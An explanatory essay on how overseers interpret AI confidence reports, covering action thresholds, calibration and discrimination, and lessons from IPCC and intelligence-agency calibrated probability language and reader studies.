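# How people misread AI uncertainty reports, and what climate assessment language teaches about reporting uncertainty

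## What does an AI uncertainty report tell the person who must act on it?

An uncertainty report is any statement or display that gives a reader some idea of how likely a claim is to be true. Weather services issue such reports as percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses phrases such as "very likely", each with an official numerical range. AI systems now attach uncertainty reports to answers, summaries, code and alarms. The reader is often an overseer, a person who must decide whether to accept, check, correct or stop the system's output. Researchers study what readers take these reports to mean and whether they then act correctly.

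Consider a company that uses a language model to copy payment dates from contracts into a table. Below one table the model adds, "An error in this table is unlikely." An employee must decide whether to check the table against the contract, which takes 5 minutes, or file it as it stands. If a wrong date gets through, fixing the problem later takes 50 minutes.

### Four steps from signal to action

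The answer depends on four steps. The model has some internal signal of how reliable its output is, such as the probabilities it gives to the words it generates. The system turns that signal into a word or number on the screen. The overseer interprets the word or number, and then she acts. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the other three work.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each of nearly 1,900 questions 20 times and rated its confidence each time. The researchers then rescaled the ratings to fit the model's actual accuracy. On three sets of questions about spotting deception, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so even an overseer who interpreted them perfectly would not have known which answers to check.

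A model's wording can also fail to convey a good uncertainty signal. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's word probabilities can track its accuracy well while the confidence it states in its answer tracks it badly, or the other way round. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes a test of whether the two match. "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose the model reads the same contract five times and produces three different dates for the final payment, yet writes below the table that errors are "unlikely", as it does below every table. That note fails to report the model's uncertainty about the date.

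People can misread confidence figures in ways that designers may not expect. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with eight American chatbot users, who saw a medical answer with confidence indicators, including a figure of 85%. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several people switched between readings during a single interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but the readings lead to different actions. Given a table of 20 dates marked 85%, a reader could conclude that there is a 15% chance of an error somewhere in the table, that exactly three dates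 are wrong, or that there is no need to check.

The last step is acting on the report. Our overseer may correctly understand that there is a 20% chance of an error and still file the table because it is late. Experiments rarely isolate this step as clearly as this example does. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for each word. Those who saw scores for each reasoning step opened the links provided on an estimated 32% of questions, against 56% for those who saw no scores. Colouring the uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Participants' accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups and did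 not differ significantly. The scores themselves may be part of the reason, since the researchers suspect that they were overconfident.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination limit how much an overseer can learn from an AI's confidence signal. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and actual frequency, so claims given 80% are true 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the signal separates correct outputs from wrong ones.

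Suppose the company's model produces 100 tables and 20 of them contain an error. System A reports a 20% chance of error on every table. It is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the tables are wrong, but it has no discrimination, because it reports the same chance of error for wrong tables as for right ones. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. System B reports a 4% chance of error on 75 tables, of which 3 are wrong, and a 68% chance on the other 25, of which 17 are wrong. It is as well calibrated as System A and also shows the overseer which tables to check.

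A system can also discriminate well without being calibrated. System C sorts the tables into the same two groups as System B but reports 1% for the safer group and 8% for the riskier one. Its ranking is as good as B's, but its numbers are far too low. The overseer needs a rule for acting on a number like 8%, and whether the error matters depends on that rule.

### The action threshold

The rule comes from weather forecasting, where the question is whether to pay for protection against a storm that may not arrive. Call the probability of an error *p*, the cost of a check *C* and the loss from a missed error *L*. Checking costs *C* whether or not there is anything to find. Not checking costs nothing if the table is right and *L* if it is wrong, which comes to *pL* on average. Checking is therefore the cheaper course when

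*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that if protection costs a tenth of the loss, they should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. The same ratio applies to the contract table. A check takes 5 minutes and a missed error loses 50, so the action threshold is 5/50, or 10%. Skipping the check loses 2 minutes on average when the chance of error is 4%, which is less than the check would take, but 15 minutes when the chance is 30%, which makes the check worthwhile.

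This assumes that the check finds every error. If it finds only half, it prevents only half the loss and the threshold doubles to 20%. The threshold also rises when errors are harder to check for. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking limits the use of these tools more than the frequency of their errors: a tool that extracts fields from documents can save money even if staff review everything, while one that makes judgements may not, because reviewing a judgement costs nearly as much as making it.

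With a threshold of 10%, the three systems can be priced over the 100 tables.

| System | Reported chance of error | Tables checked | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% on all 100 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| B | 4% on 75, 68% on 25 | 25 | 125 | 150 | 275 |
| C | 1% on 75, 8% on 25 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

System A leads the overseer to check everything, which she could have decided from the average error rate alone. System C is the worst of the three, even though it is excellent at ranking cases by risk, because both of its numbers fall below her threshold and she never checks. She could learn to check whenever C reports 8%, but only if she knew that C's figures ran low.

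Suppose the model used "unlikely" in the original sentence exactly as the IPCC defines it, to mean a probability of 0–33%, and the overseer knew the definition. Her threshold of 10% lies inside that range. She should file the table if the chance of error is 3% and check it if the chance is 30%, so she still does not know what to do. A colleague who would lose only 10 minutes to a missed error has a threshold of 50%, which is above the whole range, so he can leave the table alone. Whether a phrase is precise enough depends on the reader's threshold, which the writer usually doesn't know.

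The rule describes what an overseer ought to do. Roulston and Smith object in *The boy who cried wolf* that valuing forecasts this way ignores how people actually respond, and they add to the model a compliance rate *q*, the probability that a user acts on a warning. The expected loss after a warning is then *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. For a table with a 20% chance of error, an overseer who always heeds the warning loses 5 minutes. One who heeds it half the time loses 7.5 minutes on average, even though the warning is just as good.

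Even a reader who has all the numbers may not follow the rule. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which one AI model reviewed financial briefs that another had drafted. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. Nine lookups covered every line, so full checking was worthwhile once the error rate passed 27/600, or 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it used partial checks less than the best policy would have, which did little harm in this task. The result concerns one AI reviewer and can't be carried over to people. The test isolates the last step of the chain unusually well, since the experimenters supplied the correct probability and the time values for lookups and escaped errors.

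### Overreliance and underreliance

Most experiments with AI users don't specify how much each kind of mistake matters. They score people on appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, with several competing metrics and little agreement among them.

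People rely on AI advice both too much and too little, and underreliance is easy to overlook. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct help from an AI, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Part of any such imbalance may arise because an adviser that is usually right gives people more chances to reject correct advice.

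The same arithmetic can make an interface look better than it is. Someone who accepts all 100 contract tables without reading them scores 80% on appropriate reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a similar effect. Richer displays of the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9% because people accepted more of the correct advice, with no detectable gain in rejecting wrong advice.

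This score also doesn't match the action threshold. An overseer who files a table with a reported 4% chance of error has decided well, but if the table turns out to be wrong, the experimenter records overreliance. The two standards tend to converge over many cases but can differ on a single one, and a study with eight questions per person has few cases to average over.

### The formats, and what studies of them measure

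An uncertainty report on the contract table could take many forms:

- A verbal probability expresses the chance in a word or phrase, such as "an error is unlikely".
- A confidence score is a number for the probability that the output is correct, such as 80%.
- A verbal-numerical format prints the range beside the phrase: "unlikely (0–33%)".
- Natural frequencies count cases from one population, as in "17 of the 25 flagged tables contained an error".
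- A range gives a lower and an upper figure, such as "between 5% and 30%", which straddles a 10% threshold much as the word does.
- A prediction set lists candidate answers, "1 March or 3 May", and comes from a procedure that includes the right one at a stated rate, say 90% of the time.
- Highlighting marks the particular words or steps about which the system is least certain.

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends turning confidence into an actionable suggestion where possible. An overseer who reads "Check the final payment date" doesn't have to work out whether the AI's confidence is low enough to justify a check. The designer sets that threshold instead, and has to guess how much effort a check would take her and how much harm a missed error would do.

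These formats are hard to compare because studies measure at least three different things. Comprehension is whether the reader infers the probability the report was meant to convey. Trust is an attitude toward the source. Decision quality is whether the reader accepts, checks and rejects the right outputs. Warren and colleagues' interviews were about comprehension, but their follow-up experiment on 5,151 people was largely about trust. Each participant rated one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. On a five-point scale, answers marked as high-confidence scored 3.77 for perceived accuracy and those marked as low-confidence scored 3.62. Participants trusted verbal confidence labels more than percentages. Nobody had to accept or check an answer, so we cannot tell from the ratings which format would have led to better choices.

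Studies that measure more than one of these outcomes often find that they don't change together. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a trial of a scheduling tool in which participants felt less confident in their decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to their performance on the task, so the drop isn't evidence that showing the uncertainty did harm. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged answers lowered users' confidence and their acceptance of the AI's answers without improving accuracy.

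*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats verification as a separate outcome from skepticism and reliance when it sorts the literature. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) measured something close to verification outside the laboratory, in 368,644 exchanges where a user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. The transcripts do not record what those users believed or whether the answers they questioned were the wrong ones.

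## How does the climate panel's calibrated language work?

The IPCC publishes its assessments in volumes by three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, II covers impacts and adaptation, and III covers ways of limiting emissions. Hundreds of authors write these volumes. Readers could not compare their findings if each author meant something different by "likely", so the IPCC gives them a defined vocabulary, which it calls calibrated language. The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules. Authors can rate a finding by its likelihood, by their confidence in it, or by both.

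### The likelihood scale

A likelihood term is a phrase for the probability of an outcome. Authors may base that probability on statistics, model runs or expert judgement.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | more than 50%, up to 100% |
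| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of these ranges nest inside one another. "Likely" runs from 66% to 100%, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely. An author who writes "likely" commits only to a probability of at least 66%, and the statement stays correct if later evidence raises the probability from 70% to 95%. In everyday speech, "likely" usually suggests that the speaker could not have said anything stronger. Mastrandrea and colleagues do tell authors to choose the most informative wording, so an author who can support "very likely" should not write "likely". A reader who trusts authors to follow that advice might guess that "likely" means less than 90%, but the defined range still extends to 100%.

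At the low end of the scale, the terms cover nested ranges, which determines how useful each term is to someone with a threshold for acting. The employee with the contract table couldn't decide what to do based on "unlikely", but she could have with "very unlikely", because nothing in its range exceeds her threshold of 10%.

The boundaries between terms are deliberately "fuzzy", so a probability of 65% does not strictly rule out "likely". Where authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they replace the term with numbers, such as a range of 90–95% or a full probability distribution. They forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

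Low probabilities get negative terms because the scale is symmetric. If an outcome is "likely", every alternative to it must be "unlikely", and "very likely" pairs with "very unlikely". The guidance contains no other reason. A phrase such as "a small chance" could cover the same range as "very unlikely" while drawing attention to the possibility that the event happens, and later experiments found that this difference affects readers' judgements. Mastrandrea and colleagues knew that framing matters. They warn that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest reporting both.

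### The confidence scale

A confidence level rates how well evidence and expert agreement support a finding. Authors first rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate expert agreement as "low", "medium" or "high", and use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high.

Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but no formula converts those two ratings into a confidence level, so two teams may give different levels to the same combination. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only the two ratings. They should report findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are including them.

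Mastrandrea and colleagues say that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability. For example, two people may both say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but the one who has tossed it 10,000 times can have very high confidence in that estimate, while the one who has just picked it up has much less evidence for it.

The scale authors may use depends on how much they know. If they can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they report only evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of change or its rough size, they add a confidence level where possible. They may give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and they can then omit the confidence level.

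### One finding on both scales

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) quotes a finding about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. IPCC authors rated an abrupt transition or collapse of this circulation in the twenty-first century "very unlikely", with "high confidence".

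Under the guidance, the authors first define what the claim covers, in this case an abrupt change within this century under the emissions scenarios the report considers. This excludes a slow weakening or a collapse in 2150. Next they weigh the evidence and the agreement among experts, which here led them to high confidence. That level of confidence permits them to state a likelihood, and they put the probability at no more than 10%, which the guidance calls "very unlikely". Finally, they write a "traceable account" in the chapter so that readers can follow how they reached both ratings.

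The published sentence therefore puts the chance of collapse at 0–10%, so it is also "very likely" that no collapse occurs. "High confidence" describes how well supported that judgement is and doesn't change the range. The phrase is optional, since a likelihood for an event already implies high or very high confidence.

### From 2000 to the Seventh Assessment Report

The IPCC reached this arrangement by trial and error. In *Treatment of uncertainties in IPCC Assessment Reports*, Mastrandrea and Mach (2011) trace the panel's first common guidance to a 2000 paper by Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider, written for the Third Assessment Report. Moss and Schneider proposed a single numerical confidence scale, along with descriptions of the evidence from "speculative" to "well established". Working Group II adopted the scale. Working Group I devised a separate likelihood scale for mainly statistical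 results, and Working Group III used no calibrated language.

The IPCC (2005) guidance note for the Fourth Assessment Report made the confidence and likelihood scales official and gave both numbers. "High confidence" now meant "about 8 out of 10 chance" of being correct. The working groups still reported uncertainty differently in the 2007 report. Working Group I relied mostly on likelihood and Working Group II on confidence, while Working Group III used only ratings of evidence and agreement.

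Errors in that report led to an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies (IPCC, 2026). The reviewers wanted all three groups to adopt Working Group III's ratings of evidence and agreement, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC. The 2010 guidance made those ratings the basis of confidence and kept the likelihood scale. It also removed the numbers from the confidence levels, so the same label has had three official meanings.

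| Confidence level | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% or more | At least 9 in 10 | No number |
| Medium | 33–67% | About 5 in 10 | No number |
| Very low | 5% or less | Less than 1 in 10 | No number |

The IPCC used the 2010 note for its Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports. For the Seventh, it appointed 664 authors, who began drafting in Paris in December 2025, and it scheduled expert review of Working Group I's first draft for 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). It is unclear which uncertainty guidance these authors must follow. The 2010 note is the latest known to have governed a full assessment, but no known IPCC statement replaces it or extends it to the Seventh.

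### How authors apply the rules

The summaries for policymakers, which most readers see instead of the chapters, contain more and more calibrated language. *Uncertainty* cites a 2020 study by Janzwood, who counted the terms in three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. The summaries of the land and ocean reports had about 11 terms per page, up from an average of 4.3 in the summaries of the Fourth Assessment Report.

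Confidence levels made up 79% of the uncertainty terms in the summary on 1.5°C, 94% in the one on land and 98.5% in the one on oceans and ice. The summaries contained almost no ratings of evidence and agreement, which were common in the chapters, and almost no findings of low certainty. Janzwood also interviewed 12 authors and two members of the IPCC's governing Bureau. They explained that space was short and that governments would ask why a summary included claims its own authors doubted. Someone who reads only the summaries therefore sees mostly the better-supported findings and could easily overestimate how settled the field is.

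According to the interviews, some teams added the uncertainty terms after writing the text. Authors found it hard to stop using "likely" in its ordinary sense, and the land report has at least one "likely" that seems to have no probability behind it. Most interviewees converted evidence and agreement into confidence more or less mechanically, but two thought that stating a confidence level also meant taking personal responsibility for the judgement. Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the group that uses likelihood terms most.

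In 2018, Kause and colleagues invited a larger group, authors from the Sixth Assessment cycle, to take an online survey about the rules. Of those invited, 346 opened the survey, though many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The figure for physical scientists is rough because only 16 of them answered. One respondent asked how anyone would state the likelihood that mainstream economics is right.

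The survey then tested whether experts distinguished likelihood from confidence. Each expert saw "likely" and "very unlikely" paired with high or medium confidence, on their own and in real IPCC sentences, and gave a lower and an upper probability for each. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if the whole interval lay inside the official range.

| Phrase shown to the experts | Intervals inside the official range |
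|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This test is so strict that an expert who reads "very unlikely" as 0–12% fails it, even though the boundaries are fuzzy. The average interval for "very unlikely" was 16 points wide, too wide to fit the 10-point range. But strictness doesn't explain why accuracy fell so far when "medium confidence" replaced "high confidence". Experts who saw "medium confidence" gave wider intervals and moved both ends towards 50%, as though doubt about the evidence had changed the probability. If people who write IPCC reports do this, other readers probably do too, and studies of the public have found many other misreadings.

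Government delegates also argue over the terms, because they must approve each summary sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* describes a 2021 session in which Germany asked why it was only "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The assessment's authors answered that natural variability can be large in the near term. Saudi Arabia argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", although the official term is "more likely than not". *Uncertainty* interprets Saudi Arabia's frequent interventions as partly a way to slow the proceedings.

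### Can likelihood and confidence be kept apart?

Mastrandrea and Mach describe how two teams of authors could follow the 2005 guidance in good faith and still report the same result differently. In their example, climate models show that an outcome is very likely, but the authors have only moderate confidence that the models include every relevant process. One team reports the models' result, "very likely", and adds "medium confidence". The other lowers the term to "likely" because it thinks a likelihood should be the probability of the outcome in the real world, with all doubts included. The 2010 note allows authors to give the likelihood of an event only when they have high or very high confidence, which should rule out the first team's sentence. Yet Kause and colleagues quote an IPCC finding that pairs "very unlikely" with "medium confidence". A reader who sees only "likely" still cannot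 tell whether the authors have allowed for flaws in the models.

This matters to anyone who has to act, because an action threshold applies to the real-world probability. Take the ocean circulation again, and suppose that "high confidence" still meant an 8 in 10 chance that the analysis is correct. If it is correct, the chance of collapse is at most 10%. If it is wrong, the chance could be anything up to 100%. The overall probability could then be as high as

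0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%,

which is "unlikely" but no longer "very unlikely". Removing the numbers from the confidence scale in 2010 prevented readers from doing this sum. It did not tell them how much to allow for the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

Some critics think the separation between confidence and likelihood fails in principle. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn point out that on the subjective view of probability, a person's degree of belief in a claim is its probability, so confidence should be expressible as a number. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the IPCC's likelihoods are neither consistently long-run frequencies nor consistently degrees of belief.

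The best reason to use two scales is that a probability doesn't show how easily it might change. Suppose a company's model has a 20% error rate on 5,000 contracts of a familiar type, and someone guesses that the rate is also 20% for a type it has never processed. Both figures support the same decision today, but a small test could change the guess a lot, so the company should spend its testing budget on the new type. Confidence levels also let authors report findings when they can't justify a probability, which is common in research on policy and adaptation.

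This defence justifies reporting both likelihood and confidence, but not leaving their relationship vague. Researchers have proposed several ways to fix this. Katharine Mach and colleagues would replace the confidence levels with five grades of scientific understanding. Casey Helgeson and colleagues would attach a confidence level to each probability range, so that the same evidence might support "66–100%" with very high confidence and "90–100%" with only medium confidence. Authors would have to learn this approach, because the experts in Kause's survey did the reverse and gave wider ranges when confidence was lower. Janzwood favours a smaller change. Authors would state which analysis a likelihood comes from, then rate their confidence in the finding separately. One author Janzwood interviewed thought that putting both ratings on one claim would mostly confuse people.

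### Other official vocabularies

Intelligence agencies faced the same problem earlier. In 1964 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, published a scale on which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. US intelligence analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines "unlikely" as 20–45%, "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which the IPCC allows.

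Unlike the IPCC's ranges, the directive's don't overlap, so a climate author would call an event with a 5% probability "unlikely," but for an intelligence analyst that probability is well below "unlikely." The difference would change what the employee does with her contract table. Under the directive, "an error is unlikely" means a chance of 20% or more, which is at least twice her threshold, so she should check the table.

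## Do readers understand the defined phrases, and does adding numbers help?

An official definition helps only readers who know it and use it. The IPCC prints its table of likelihood terms in its reports, but someone who reads "very unlikely" in a summary may still give it its everyday meaning. Since 2009, psychologists have measured what readers think the defined phrases mean. They have also tested a simple remedy, the verbal-numerical format, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)".

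### Thirteen sentences from a climate report

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, on subjects such as heat waves, melting ice and tropical cyclones. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" in one. After each sentence, they used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values those authors could have meant.

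The researchers split the volunteers into four groups:

- The control group saw the sentences alone.
- The translation group could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button.
- The wide group saw the official range in the sentence, next to the phrase.
- The narrow group saw a smaller range from within the official one, 5 points wide for "very likely" and "very unlikely" and 10 points wide for the other terms.

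The strictest test was whether a volunteer's whole interval, from lowest to highest value, lay inside the official range. Across the four main terms, 6% of intervals in the control group and 14% in the translation group passed. The climate experts in Kause's survey did better on a similar test but still failed at least half the time. For "very unlikely", about half the volunteers in each group gave intervals that missed the official range completely, because even the lowest value they thought possible was above 10%.

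The best estimates were closer to what the IPCC intended. The table shows the median for volunteers whose sentence had no range (the control and translation groups) and for those whose sentence included one (the wide and narrow groups).

| Phrase | Official range | Median without a range in the sentence | Median with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
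| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence didn't include a numerical range, the typical volunteer gave the same figure for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". With the ranges printed, the typical figures differed, but the median for "very unlikely" was still 17%, even though the sentence put the probability below 10%. Across all five terms, the share of best estimates outside the official range was 53% without printed ranges and 41% with them. Among volunteers who saw no ranges, 64% put phrases in the wrong order at least once, for example by giving "very unlikely" a higher figure than "unlikely", compared with 50% of those who saw the ranges.

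Psychologists call the main pattern regressive reading: people take a phrase to mean a probability closer to 50% than its author intended.

The experiment probably exaggerated the misreading, because some of its sentences contained double negatives. To get enough sentences with "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the researchers rewrote four of the IPCC's, and three of these ended up with double negatives. One said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. A reader who overlooks the "not" will give a high number where a low one is correct. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed the answers and suspected that the double negatives had confused some people, but they couldn't tell from the data how many. They also compared the heat wave sentence with its positive version, which said that heat waves were "very likely" to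 become more frequent. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. The volunteers' best estimates added up to 112% on average, so most people seem to have coped with the "not" reasonably well. The double negatives also can't explain why the median for "very likely" fell short of 90%.

### The same test in 24 countries

Budescu and three colleagues repeated the experiment in a much larger study published in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the main findings. The team collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, two for each of the four main terms. One group could consult the IPCC's table, while the other saw the term's numerical range in every sentence.

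| Phrase | Best estimates inside the official range, table available | Best estimates inside the official range, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

Printed ranges roughly doubled the share of correct answers for the two extreme phrases and helped less with the others. In every sample, readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than their definitions, and the printed ranges reduced this error. The ranges also made interpretations more similar across languages, which is useful for a report that governments read in translation. But about 60% of best estimates still fell outside the range shown on the screen.

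This experiment had no group without access to the table, but many participants made little use of it, opening it for only about one sentence in eight (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). An earlier study, *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012), did include such a group. Best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with the phrase alone, 19% with the table available and 30% with the range in the sentence. Providing the table, as the IPCC does, made no useful difference.

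### Four ways to show the definition

These experiments all used the IPCC's ranges, so they can't show how much of the misreading came from the ranges. Wintle and colleagues instead used the vocabulary of Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose ranges don't overlap. Their 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse, and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writers meant.

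Participants saw the phrase alone, with a link to the full table, with its range in a tooltip that appeared on hover, or with its range in brackets.

| Format | Best estimates inside the official range | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 59% | 32% |
| Link to the table | 64% | 39% |
| Tooltip | 65% | 40% |
| Range in brackets | 82% | 66% |

Overlap is the width shared by the reader's interval and the official range, divided by the total width they cover together. If a reader says 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points out of 19, or 53%. A narrow answer can score low even when it falls entirely inside the official range. An answer of 10–15%, for example, scores only 33%. Readers' best estimates are easier to interpret, and 18% of them were still wrong when the range appeared beside the phrase.

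The link and the tooltip helped little, mainly because most people didn't use them. Only 47% of the participants with a link opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. Of those with a tooltip, 46% reported using it, even though the instructions mentioned it. Among people who used these aids, overlap was 44% for the table and 49% for the tooltip, well below the 66% for brackets. Some of that gain may only reflect differences between people who look up definitions and people who don't. If an AI product defines "unlikely" on a help page, most users will probably never see the definition.

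Organisations often resist putting numbers in the text because they fear the numbers will look more scientific than they are. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that included them between 2004 and 2011, in phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff objected at first but grew used to the numbers, and the unit's Alan Barnes reported that people paid more attention to the analysts' judgements.

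Across the four experiments, putting the range in the sentence raised the share of correct best estimates by 11 to 18 percentage points. Without the range, the share was about 20% in the 2012 experiment and about 60% in the one on intelligence reports, a much larger difference. These two experiments had different participants, subject matter and official ranges, which together affected accuracy more than adding the range did.

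### Why do readings drift towards 50%?

Part of the drift comes from how the researchers scored the answers. "Very likely" means 90% to 100%, so answers outside that range can only be too low. Similarly, answers outside the ranges for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" can only be too high, because both ranges start at 0%. Counting answers outside the IPCC's ranges can therefore detect only errors towards the middle or past it. The medians are better evidence, as are results from a vocabulary whose ranges readers can miss on either side.

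Directive 203 has such ranges, and the drift towards 50% was less consistent with them. Participants read the most extreme phrases as closer to 50% than the directive intends, but they read "likely" and "unlikely" as *more* extreme. Their average best estimate for "likely" was 73%, in the upper part of its 55–80% range, and for "unlikely" it was 29%, in the lower part of its 20–45% range.

Disagreement between people accounts for some of the drift in averages. If an author means 95%, a reader can overestimate by at most 5 points but underestimate by as many as 95, so random variation lowers the average. People who choose 50% to mean "I don't know" lower it further. Readers disagreed widely in Illinois, where a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Each person's answers were fairly stable from one sentence to the next, and neither age nor sex explained the differences.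 Kucharski reports a similar result from a large online quiz in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, with Americans giving estimates only about 3% higher than Britons for the same phrase. But disagreement doesn't explain all of the drift, because random variation should leave the median reader roughly right, and the median reader in Illinois put "very unlikely" at 33%.

**Readers' beliefs about the event** also affect their answers. Budescu, Por and Broomell found that readings varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change, but the benefit of printed ranges did not. Doubt about climate change could produce regressive reading in the 2009 sentences, because a sceptic would lower the probability that heat waves will become more frequent and raise the probability that they won't, moving both answers towards 50%. But a convinced reader should do the opposite, and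 Budescu and colleagues found no consistent link between their volunteers' attitudes and their answers. Political orientation also didn't predict best estimates for the intelligence statements, where readers still placed the extreme phrases closer to 50%. Beliefs explain some of the differences between readers better than they explain the general drift towards 50%.

**Base rates** matter because readers may combine a phrase with what they already know about how common the event is. In a 1986 study, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found that people assign higher numbers to the same phrase when it describes a more common event. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to a phrase that means 95% and to her own expectation. She will read the phrase as 72.5% if she expected 50%, and as 95% if she expected 95%. Base rates therefore produce regressive reading when the reader has no strong expectation, as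 is probably true of most people reading about ancient sea levels. The Illinois results offer limited support. Volunteers gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about extremely hot nights than in one about melting ice, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences overall.

Training may not remove such effects. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that weather forecasters, who learn to associate phrases with particular numbers, still vary their interpretations with context as much as other people do. An employee overseeing an AI system who knows that one contract table in a hundred contains an error can reasonably take a vague "unlikely" to mean about 1%. But if the system has already taken that error rate into account, she mistakenly counts it twice.

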